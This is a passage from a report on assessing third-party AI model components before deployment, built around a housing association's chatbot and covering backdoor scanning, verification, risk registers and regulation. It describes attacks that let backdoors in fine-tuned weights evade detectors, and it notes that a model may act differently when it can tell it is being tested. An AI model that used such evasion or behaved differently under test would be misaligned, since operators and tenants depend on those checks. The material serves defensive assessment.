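A buyer cannot safely make either assumption. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites evidence that weight-based detection of poisoned adapters gets much worse as models grow. A common measure is the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned adapter above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. That probability fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

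Khilar's method identifies a fragment of the trigger by finding which candidate fragments the early layers have become unusually sensitive to, compared with at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top candidate out of about 50,000 was part of the real trigger. Khilar then built attacks against the method. In one, the attacker added the detector's score to the training as a penalty. The method then found none of eight backdoors, which still worked as well as before. Another attack, which left the scanned layers untrained and filled them with misleading changes, defeated the method on all 16 models tried.

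*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on the same backdoored models with 4 billion weights. The best method translated the changes in the weights into words and ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers had to know that word beforehand to score the methods. An assessor would not know it and would need to spot the suspicious word in a long list.

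Petrowitsch and colleagues' attacks on the methods are more instructive than their ranking. When the attacker trained the model to match the base model on ordinary text, comparing outputs or internal activity no longer worked, but comparing weights did. When the attacker rearranged the network's internal units, comparing weights failed, but comparing outputs or internal activity still worked. No method withstood both attacks, so it makes sense to use one of each type. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger phrase just as highly in these models, so it was detecting the phrase's presence in the training data rather than its effect on behaviour.

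Security companies are starting to offer tools of this kind. In November 2026, CrowdStrike announced a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment (*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*). Before relying on any such tool, a buyer should ask how many clean adapters it was tested on, how large the models were, and whether anyone tried to evade it.

The association can't use these methods to isolate the changes made by fine-tuning, because the third party published only the 4-bit copy. Comparing that copy with the original model would also pick up billions of rounding errors. This is another reason to press for the uncompressed weights.

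### Interpretability audits

An interpretability audit tries to work out what a model's internal activity represents and whether any of it points to a hidden aim or condition. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the activity while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that such probes detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Building the probes did not require knowing the trigger for the misbehaviour.

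A probe can detect a backdoor only when the trigger is present, so it won't expose a dormant one before purchase. It is more useful for monitoring a model in use, provided the operator itself runs the model. The results come from models that researchers backdoored in a known way, and other hidden behaviour may leave different traces.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of working backwards from a known bad action to the situation that triggers it. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the action, then compared these with a catalogue of patterns whose meaning was roughly known. In toy models, this recovered triggers such as a particular year, but it failed in more realistic models. For now, this kind of audit can suggest tests, but it gives a buyer little reassurance if it finds nothing.

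### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

How worried an assessor should be about a flagged model depends on how common backdoors are, as well as on the detector's detection and false-alarm rates. Nobody knows how common backdoors are in published models. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, the results would be as follows.

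| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| **All** | **2,093** | **97,907** | **100,000** |

Of the 2,093 flagged models, 95, or about 4.5%, have a backdoor. A flag raises the probability of a backdoor 45-fold, but a flagged model is still much more likely to be clean. If the false-alarm rate were 20%, which Microsoft's test on 13 clean models could not rule out, the share of flagged models with a backdoor would fall to about 0.5%.

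An assessor should therefore follow up an alarm with a different kind of evidence. An alarm from a second detector with the same rates would raise the probability from 4.5% to about 69%, but only if the two detectors' errors were unrelated, and an unusual but harmless fine-tune might well set off both. A tool that identifies a possible trigger phrase is more helpful, because the assessor can try the phrase and see what happens.

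The 5 backdoored models that pass are harder to deal with, because nothing distinguishes them from the clean models that pass. On these figures, a pass usefully reduces the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. But the 95% detection rate applies only to backdoors like those in the detector's tests. If half of all real backdoors are of a kind the detector can't detect, it catches 47.5% overall, and a pass reduces the probability only to about 1 in 1,900. The undetectability theorem and Khilar's attacks are good reasons to think that some backdoors are of that kind.

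### Formal verification

The other methods sample inputs or look for signs of trouble. Formal verification proves something about a whole set of inputs at once. The assessor specifies a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and a program tries to show that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X,

where f is the network. If it succeeds, there are no exceptions in X, and any backdoor trigger in X is harmless as far as the property goes. Otherwise the program may find an input that breaks the property, or run out of time and give no answer.

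Many of these programs work by tracking ranges. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its value must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The program passes such ranges from layer to layer, but they become too wide because simple ranges ignore connections between values. If a later neuron subtracts a from itself, the true answer is always 0, but the range calculation gives −0.2 to 0.2. The program can tighten the ranges by splitting the inputs into smaller sets and checking each one, but the number of sets can double with every split. Because this can take too long to be practical, verification does not contradict the undetectability theorem, which concerns tests that run in reasonable time.

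*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers ran the competing tools on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights, which appeared in 18 problems with a combined time limit of six hours. The tools did not necessarily solve all 18.

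The competition's network for language was a sentence classifier with about 4,000 weights and 30 numbers as input. A chat model with 8 billion weights is 58 times the size of the competition's largest network and 2 million times the size of the sentence classifier. Some newer tools can handle larger networks because they give a probability instead of a proof, which makes them more like ordinary testing.

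A proof's reliability also depends on the tool and on the computer's arithmetic. The competition deducted 150 points when a tool gave a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a correct one. The proofs are mostly based on exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, so an input very close to the boundary of Y may fall on different sides of it on different machines.

Model size is only one reason it is hard to prove how a chat model will behave. "Every small change in brightness" describes an exact set of images, but nobody can write down all the letters a tenant might paste or all the answers that give correct housing advice. The association can still get something close to a proof for the ordinary software around the model. The rules that decide which record the assistant may open and which address it may email have few inputs, so a developer can check every combination of login, tenancy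 type and address.

### A test plan for the housing association

The association can now assign a method to each part of the state that might vary. The amounts below are invented, but realistic for a small organisation.

| Part of the state | Method | Amount of testing | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trigger reconstruction on the third party's model | One scan for each release | Topic and style triggers, and backdoors built to evade the scanner |
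| Prompt, tools, language and length | Combination testing | 9 set-ups with 60 questions each | Most groups of three or more settings; languages other than English and Polish |
| Pasted letters, repair descriptions and tool results | Adversarial search | Two people for three days | Attacks that they don't think of or have no time for |
| Personal details | The same questions with and without the detail | 3,800 of each, for benefits only | Every other detail |
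| Date | The standard questions with the date changed | 5 dates with 60 questions each | All other dates |
| Compression and serving settings | The standard set of harmful requests | 500 requests, repeated after each change | Harms that the set doesn't include |
| Weak results in any test | Elicitation with better prompts | As needed | Abilities that only further training would reveal |
| Access to records and email addresses | Exhaustive checks of the ordinary software | Every combination of login, tenancy type and address | What the assistant says within its permissions |

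At 30 seconds an answer, marking the four fixed sets of questions takes about 74 hours. Adversarial search adds 48, bringing the total to roughly 120 hours, or three working weeks for one person. Just over half of that time goes on testing a single personal detail. The association could reduce the marking time by having another model mark the answers, but someone would have to check a sample, and a model that marks 2% of answers wrongly could hide a difference between 2% and 3%.

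The scan should come first, because finding a working trigger would make most of the other tests unnecessary. The association can check whether the scanner works on a 4-bit file by planting a harmless backdoor in its own copy of the original model, compressing that copy in the same way and scanning it. If the scanner misses the planted backdoor, a clean scan of the third party's model is very little evidence that the model has no backdoor.

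Some states fall outside the whole plan:

- later changes to models inside the suppliers' tools
- text that builds up in the repair log over months, since the tests last only three weeks
- subjects that the staff who wrote the questions did not think of
- real conversations in which the model behaves differently because it can tell them from tests, although test questions copied from real enquiries, with the personal details replaced, make this less likely.

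## From findings to a decision to use, restrict or reject the component

An assessment produces different kinds of findings, such as a missing signature, 14 harmful answers out of 500, a supplier's promise to announce changes, and a list of untested states. Someone must then decide whether to use the component, use it with restrictions, or reject it. No formula reliably turns such findings into a decision, but several methods help.

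### Risk registers and their scores

A risk register is a table with one row for each way the component could cause harm. A useful row lists the harm and who would suffer it, the evidence, the controls, the residual risk (what remains after the controls), the person who accepts that risk, and a review date. Many organisations also rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings to get a score.

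Multiplying likelihood by severity can put risks in the wrong order, because the ratings are ranks, not quantities. Suppose each step on either scale stands for a tenfold increase. A rare but terrible leak, with likelihood 1 and severity 5, scores 5. A day-long failure of the repairs tool, with likelihood 2 and severity 3, scores 6, although its expected harm is only a tenth of the leak's. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that such tables can do worse than chance when the severe harms are also rare, as is common in security.

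The bands also hide differences within each band. If likelihood 3 means "one to ten times a year", a control that cuts wrong emails from nine to two a year leaves the score unchanged.

Assessors often have no basis for rating the likelihood of a problem in an AI component, as with backdoors. They tend to write "low" because they have found no record of a problem. It would be better to write "not known" and decide on severity alone.

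### Grading controls from 0 to 3

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) grade the defences to avoid guessing at likelihood. An assessor checks up to 62 controls against specified files and records, and scores each from 0 to 3. For limits on how fast people can send requests, for example, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer, and 3 a limit that adapts. A control with no visible evidence gets 0.

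Fixed rules then combine the scores. Each defence listed in MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks described earlier, depends on some mandatory controls and some alternatives. Its strength is

min(weakest mandatory control, strongest alternative).

If a defence has mandatory controls rated 3 and 1 and alternatives rated 0 and 2, its strength is min(1, 2) = 1. Each attack is then rated for feasibility. If any core defence against an attack has strength 0, the attack gets the highest feasibility rating, 3. An attack gets 0 only if every core defence has strength 3 and every optional one has at least 2. The system's owner separately rates the attack's impact from 0 to 3.

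Huang and colleagues used a logic solver to check 302 conditions across all possible scores and found no violations, so a stronger control can never make an attack look more feasible. This proves the rules are consistent, but the framework doesn't estimate how often attacks happen, and the researchers didn't test whether its ratings match real ones.

The researchers tried the method on five open-source projects, using the 15 controls that an outsider could check in a public code repository and giving every attack the same impact. When they hypothetically gave up to eight controls the top score, the total of feasibility times impact fell by 7% to 18%. But in every project at least one attack stayed at the highest feasibility because a core defence was still missing. When they added a software inventory and a code scan to two of the projects, one attack out of 54 in each project dropped by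 one feasibility level.

Two assessors scored the same controls in two projects and agreed exactly on 18 of 30 scores. Eleven of the other 12 differed by only one level, which Huang and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. But in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not, and under the rules, a 0 has a very different effect from a 1. The results also depend on the policy behind the rules. When the researchers made every control mandatory, all five projects got the worst possible total before and after the improvements.

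The framework is best used as a checklist that shows which missing defence keeps an attack feasible. The total score is much less useful.

### Updating the estimate in operation

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, start from the other end and define risk as expected harm:

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω),

where ω is a possible outcome, L(ω) is how much harm it does and p(ω) is its probability. They divide R approximately into risks from datasets, hardware and models, and give each a budget. Each part starts with an estimate based on what people already know about it (the prior). While the system runs, CENTRY predicts its interactions, compares them with what happens, and uses the surprises to update the three estimates. If an estimate gets too high, it can restrict the part concerned, for example by switching to another model.

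A much simpler calculation shows how such updating works. Suppose the housing association starts with an estimate that 1 conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, and gives that estimate as much weight as 1,000 observed conversations. After a month of 3,000 conversations without a failure, the estimate falls to 1 in 4,000.

A component with a dormant backdoor would show the same month of good behaviour, so the risk estimate would fall even though the danger was unchanged. CENTRY's more elaborate model is also limited to the evidence in the interactions. Banerjee and Raju also acknowledge that behaviour alone may not show which part of the system caused a problem.

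Their support consists of mathematical guarantees and an illustrative example. The risks are guaranteed to stay within budget only if, among other things, the probabilities are well calibrated and a working intervention is available. A small organisation would struggle to show either. It can still use the basic idea by writing down its estimate before launch, logging failures, and deciding in advance how many failures would make it switch a tool off.

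An assessor can use Huang and colleagues' grades before launch because they require only documents and settings, whereas most of CENTRY's evidence comes after launch. Neither proposal helps much with a harmful state that has never occurred or been tested.

### Deciding about states that nobody could test

For such states, the assessor can assume that the harmful behaviour will occur and work out how much damage it could do. This takes four steps:

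1. List everything the component can read, change, send or spend, including through its tools.
2. For each item, work out the most damage a single action could do, and how many actions could take place before someone stopped them.
3. Remove or narrow permissions until the organisation could accept that damage.
4. Check in ordinary software that the new limits hold, and test the system again, since it is now in a different state.

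Step 3 fits provision 5.1.2-6 of the ETSI standard, under which an AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and the risks of those permissions must be assessed.

Suppose the association's first design lets the assistant open any tenancy record and email any address, and staff check the logs once a week. In the worst case, a hijacked assistant could send out the records of all 9,000 homes before anyone noticed. If the records system opens only the logged-in tenant's record, an attacker with one stolen password gets one record. A faulty update that leaks data in every conversation could still affect about 700 conversations in a week. If staff have to approve every email, the assistant can't send any by itself.

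A single disclosure could get someone killed, so the association cannot base its decision on the number of records alone. In the earlier joint tenancy example, having staff approve emails would not fully protect the partner who moved out, because the assistant could still give the new address in the chat. The association therefore has to change what the records tool returns, so that the assistant never receives letters or another tenant's contact details.

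Sometimes a component cannot do its job without the permission that makes it dangerous. If the association could not run the assistant without giving it access to every tenant's letters, and could not accept the worst result of that access, it should reject the design even if all the tests went well.

Bad advice needs a different control. For evictions, the association can use ordinary software to show a text written by its legal staff, with a phone number, whenever a message contains words such as "eviction" or "court". Some tenants will describe an eviction without using any of those words, and they could still get bad advice.

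### The housing association's decision

Suppose the third party never replies to the association's questions. Its model has no signature and no published tests, and it complied with far more harmful requests than the association's own 4-bit copy of the original. The association rejects the third party's model and uses its own copy, under the original developer's licence. It loses the customer-service training but has evidence tracing its copy back to the developer's signature. Because it made this comparison early, it can do most of its planned testing on the model it will run.

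It also replaces automatic email with drafts that staff must approve. Under provision 5.1.4-3, an operator that relies on human oversight to control a risk has to build and verify technical measures that make the oversight work. The approval screen could show the recipient, the tenancy and any attachment side by side, and the server should block unapproved drafts from being sent.

The association can measure how well this works by planting wrong drafts among the real ones. If staff catch 45 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 97%. If there are 3.6 wrong emails a year, as assumed earlier, about 0.1 to 0.8 of them would still get through. That range doesn't account for the uncertainty in the 3.6, and staff may get less careful once the planted drafts stop.

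The main rows of the register might then read as follows.

| Risk | Controls | What remains | Estimate | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email goes to the wrong person | Staff approve each draft; the server blocks the rest | Mistakes that staff miss | 0.1 to 0.8 a year | Head of customer services |
| The assistant reveals a joint tenant's new address | The records tool withholds letters and other tenants' contact details | An address that someone typed into a repair note | Not known | Chief executive |
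| A tenant gets the wrong deadline for an eviction | Fixed text and a phone number | Questions that the word list misses | Measure in a monthly sample | Head of housing |
| The original model has a backdoor | Verified source; trigger scan; narrow permissions | Harmful or false replies in the chat | Not known | Chief executive |
| A tool supplier changes its model | Notice in the contract; monthly tests | Changes between tests | Not known | Head of IT |

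Two of these rows need more work before launch. Staff should search the repair notes for addresses, or the tool should leave the notes out for joint tenancies. The association should also run its test plan on its own copy of the model, since most results for the third party's version don't apply to it.

ETSI accepts that some risk will remain in AI systems despite controls, and lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their tolerance for risk. Whoever accepts the remaining risk should therefore have the authority to switch the system off. A junior project manager who signs the risk register doesn't have the authority to accept the risk of a death on the organisation's behalf.

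### Who has to supply and keep the evidence

The EU's AI Act divides duties between component suppliers and those who build systems from the components. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. For models already on the market at that time, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

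The Act requires more when a component goes into a high-risk system, such as one that helps decide who gets a job or a public benefit. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The system's provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most stand-alone systems. Buyers should check the amended text before relying on either date.

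Organisations that use a free model may receive much less information about it. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, says the Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some of the duties to document their models and share information about them. These providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content. Cooley also warns that organisations that run such models themselves may have no supplier to compensate them for harmful or discriminatory outputs.

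Someone who fine-tunes a model may not have most of these duties. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so a two-word description of the data, like the one on the third party's page, might be lawful.

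The association is in the UK, so the Act probably doesn't bind it. It can still ask the original developer for the documents that European customers receive, and it has to keep its own data protection impact assessment.

In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies buying large language models to ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report bad outputs. These are useful for any buyer to request, but they don't prove a model's lineage or replace a test of the buyer's own system.

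### Excluding models by country of origin

Some people would exclude models from certain countries before any testing. On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes an investigation into where the models come from, how developers trained them and how companies acquire them. Smalley reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that the 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and creating an AI bill of materials.

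The chairs' main comparison is with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove their equipment, years after the first warnings. A model could be harder to find than this equipment, since companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The report adds that some Chinese developers have begun to tighten their licences, and that the models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) also compares Chinese companies' open-weight strategy with Huawei's, arguing that they give the weights away, sell the services around them and control the resulting dependence.

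Another complaint comes from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), which accuse six Chinese developers in a joint advisory of breaking American companies' terms by harvesting outputs from those companies' models for training. This may be a good reason for sanctions, but it is weak evidence that a model will harm its users. It matters to a buyer mainly because later sanctions could cut off updates.

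The critics wrote before the report came out, and mostly opposed broader bans than the one it recommends. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 American startups warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. An industry letter on Microsoft's website (2026) concedes that modified weights are difficult to trace or reverse, but opposes a general ban on open weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US had no blanket ban on Chinese models as of October.

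The startups and Microsoft have commercial reasons to want open models, and their economic arguments don't address the chairs' concern about hidden behaviour. That concern has some support. No test can show that an arbitrary model has no backdoors, and CrowdStrike's results on Tibet suggest that a developer's political environment can affect unrelated work. But the limits of testing apply to American models too, and a rule based on the publisher's country would have allowed the Nemotron models that NVIDIA built on Chinese weights.

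Excluding foreign models makes most sense where a foreign government has a strong motive to interfere and the operator can't limit the damage, as in software that controls a power grid. For an assistant that answers questions about rent, tight permissions protect tenants from a bad model whatever its origin. Cooley takes a similar view for companies in general, treating foreign origin as a matter for due diligence and not a bar to adoption. Its checklist covers trade restrictions on the developer and planning for the loss of the model.

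### What should trigger a new assessment

Provision 5.4.1-2 of the ETSI standard recommends that developers treat major system updates as new versions of a model, and test and evaluate them again, but it doesn't define "major". The recommendation isn't addressed to operators; they have a firmer duty under provision 5.1.3-1.1, which covers new and changed settings.

Suppliers' descriptions of an update are a poor guide to how much testing it needs, because retraining a model on the same data can noticeably change how often it refuses requests. It is safer to start from what changed when deciding how much to test.

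| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, adapter or compression method | File and lineage checks, trigger scan, and the standard tests |
| New tool or wider permission | The worst-damage calculation, and tests that combine the tool with the others |
| New data source | Attacks through that source, and the data protection assessment |
| Newly disclosed vulnerability or incident | A check of versions and conditions, then tests of the fix |
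| New purpose or group of users | The description of use, then every result that depends on it |
| No known change | A short sample of tests each month, and a full review each year |

The association can detect some of these changes automatically, for example by refusing to load a file whose hash has changed. Others depend on a supplier's notice or on staff remembering to report them. The association should keep the last approved version to fall back on while it assesses a new one. If a serious flaw appears in the email tool, staff can turn that tool off the same day and keep the rest of the assistant running.

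### Cost and a proportionate minimum

A small organisation may be unable to afford all this, but there is little good evidence on what component assessments cost. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system costing about €170,000, and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. It estimated that human oversight would cost the system's users €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These forecasts were for whole systems under a future law, so they give only a rough idea of what assessing a component might cost.

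The association's test plan takes about 120 hours, or £3,600 if staff time costs £30 an hour. Approving emails could cost as much every year. If one conversation in ten produces a draft, and each draft takes two minutes to check, staff will spend 10 hours a month checking drafts. The association could reduce this by letting ordinary software send standard letters that contain no personal details, and having staff approve only the rest.

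A stronger objection is that assessments turn into paperwork. In the exercise by Huang and colleagues, the assessors disagreed most where documents described a practice but nothing in the repository showed that anyone followed it. A register full of such descriptions can look thorough without protecting anyone. For each entry, the assessor should be able to say which result would have changed the decision. If no result would have changed it, the assessor can probably remove the entry.

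For a component that has no access to personal data and can't send, buy or change anything, a small organisation could do the following in about a day:

1. Record the source, version, licence and file hash, and use a weights-only format if there is one.
2. Search for advisories and read the model card.
3. List what the component can reach, and write down the worst thing it could do.
4. Ask it 60 questions copied from real enquiries, and spend an hour trying to make it misbehave.
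5. Write one page with the decision, the open risks, the name of the person who accepts them, and the changes that would reopen the assessment.

Sixty answers without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 5%, so this minimum is too low for a component that can read tenants' records. Housing associations that want the same model could share the cost of the file checks, the trigger scan and the standard tests, provided they all run a file with the same hash. Each would still have to work out what its own version of the assistant can do.
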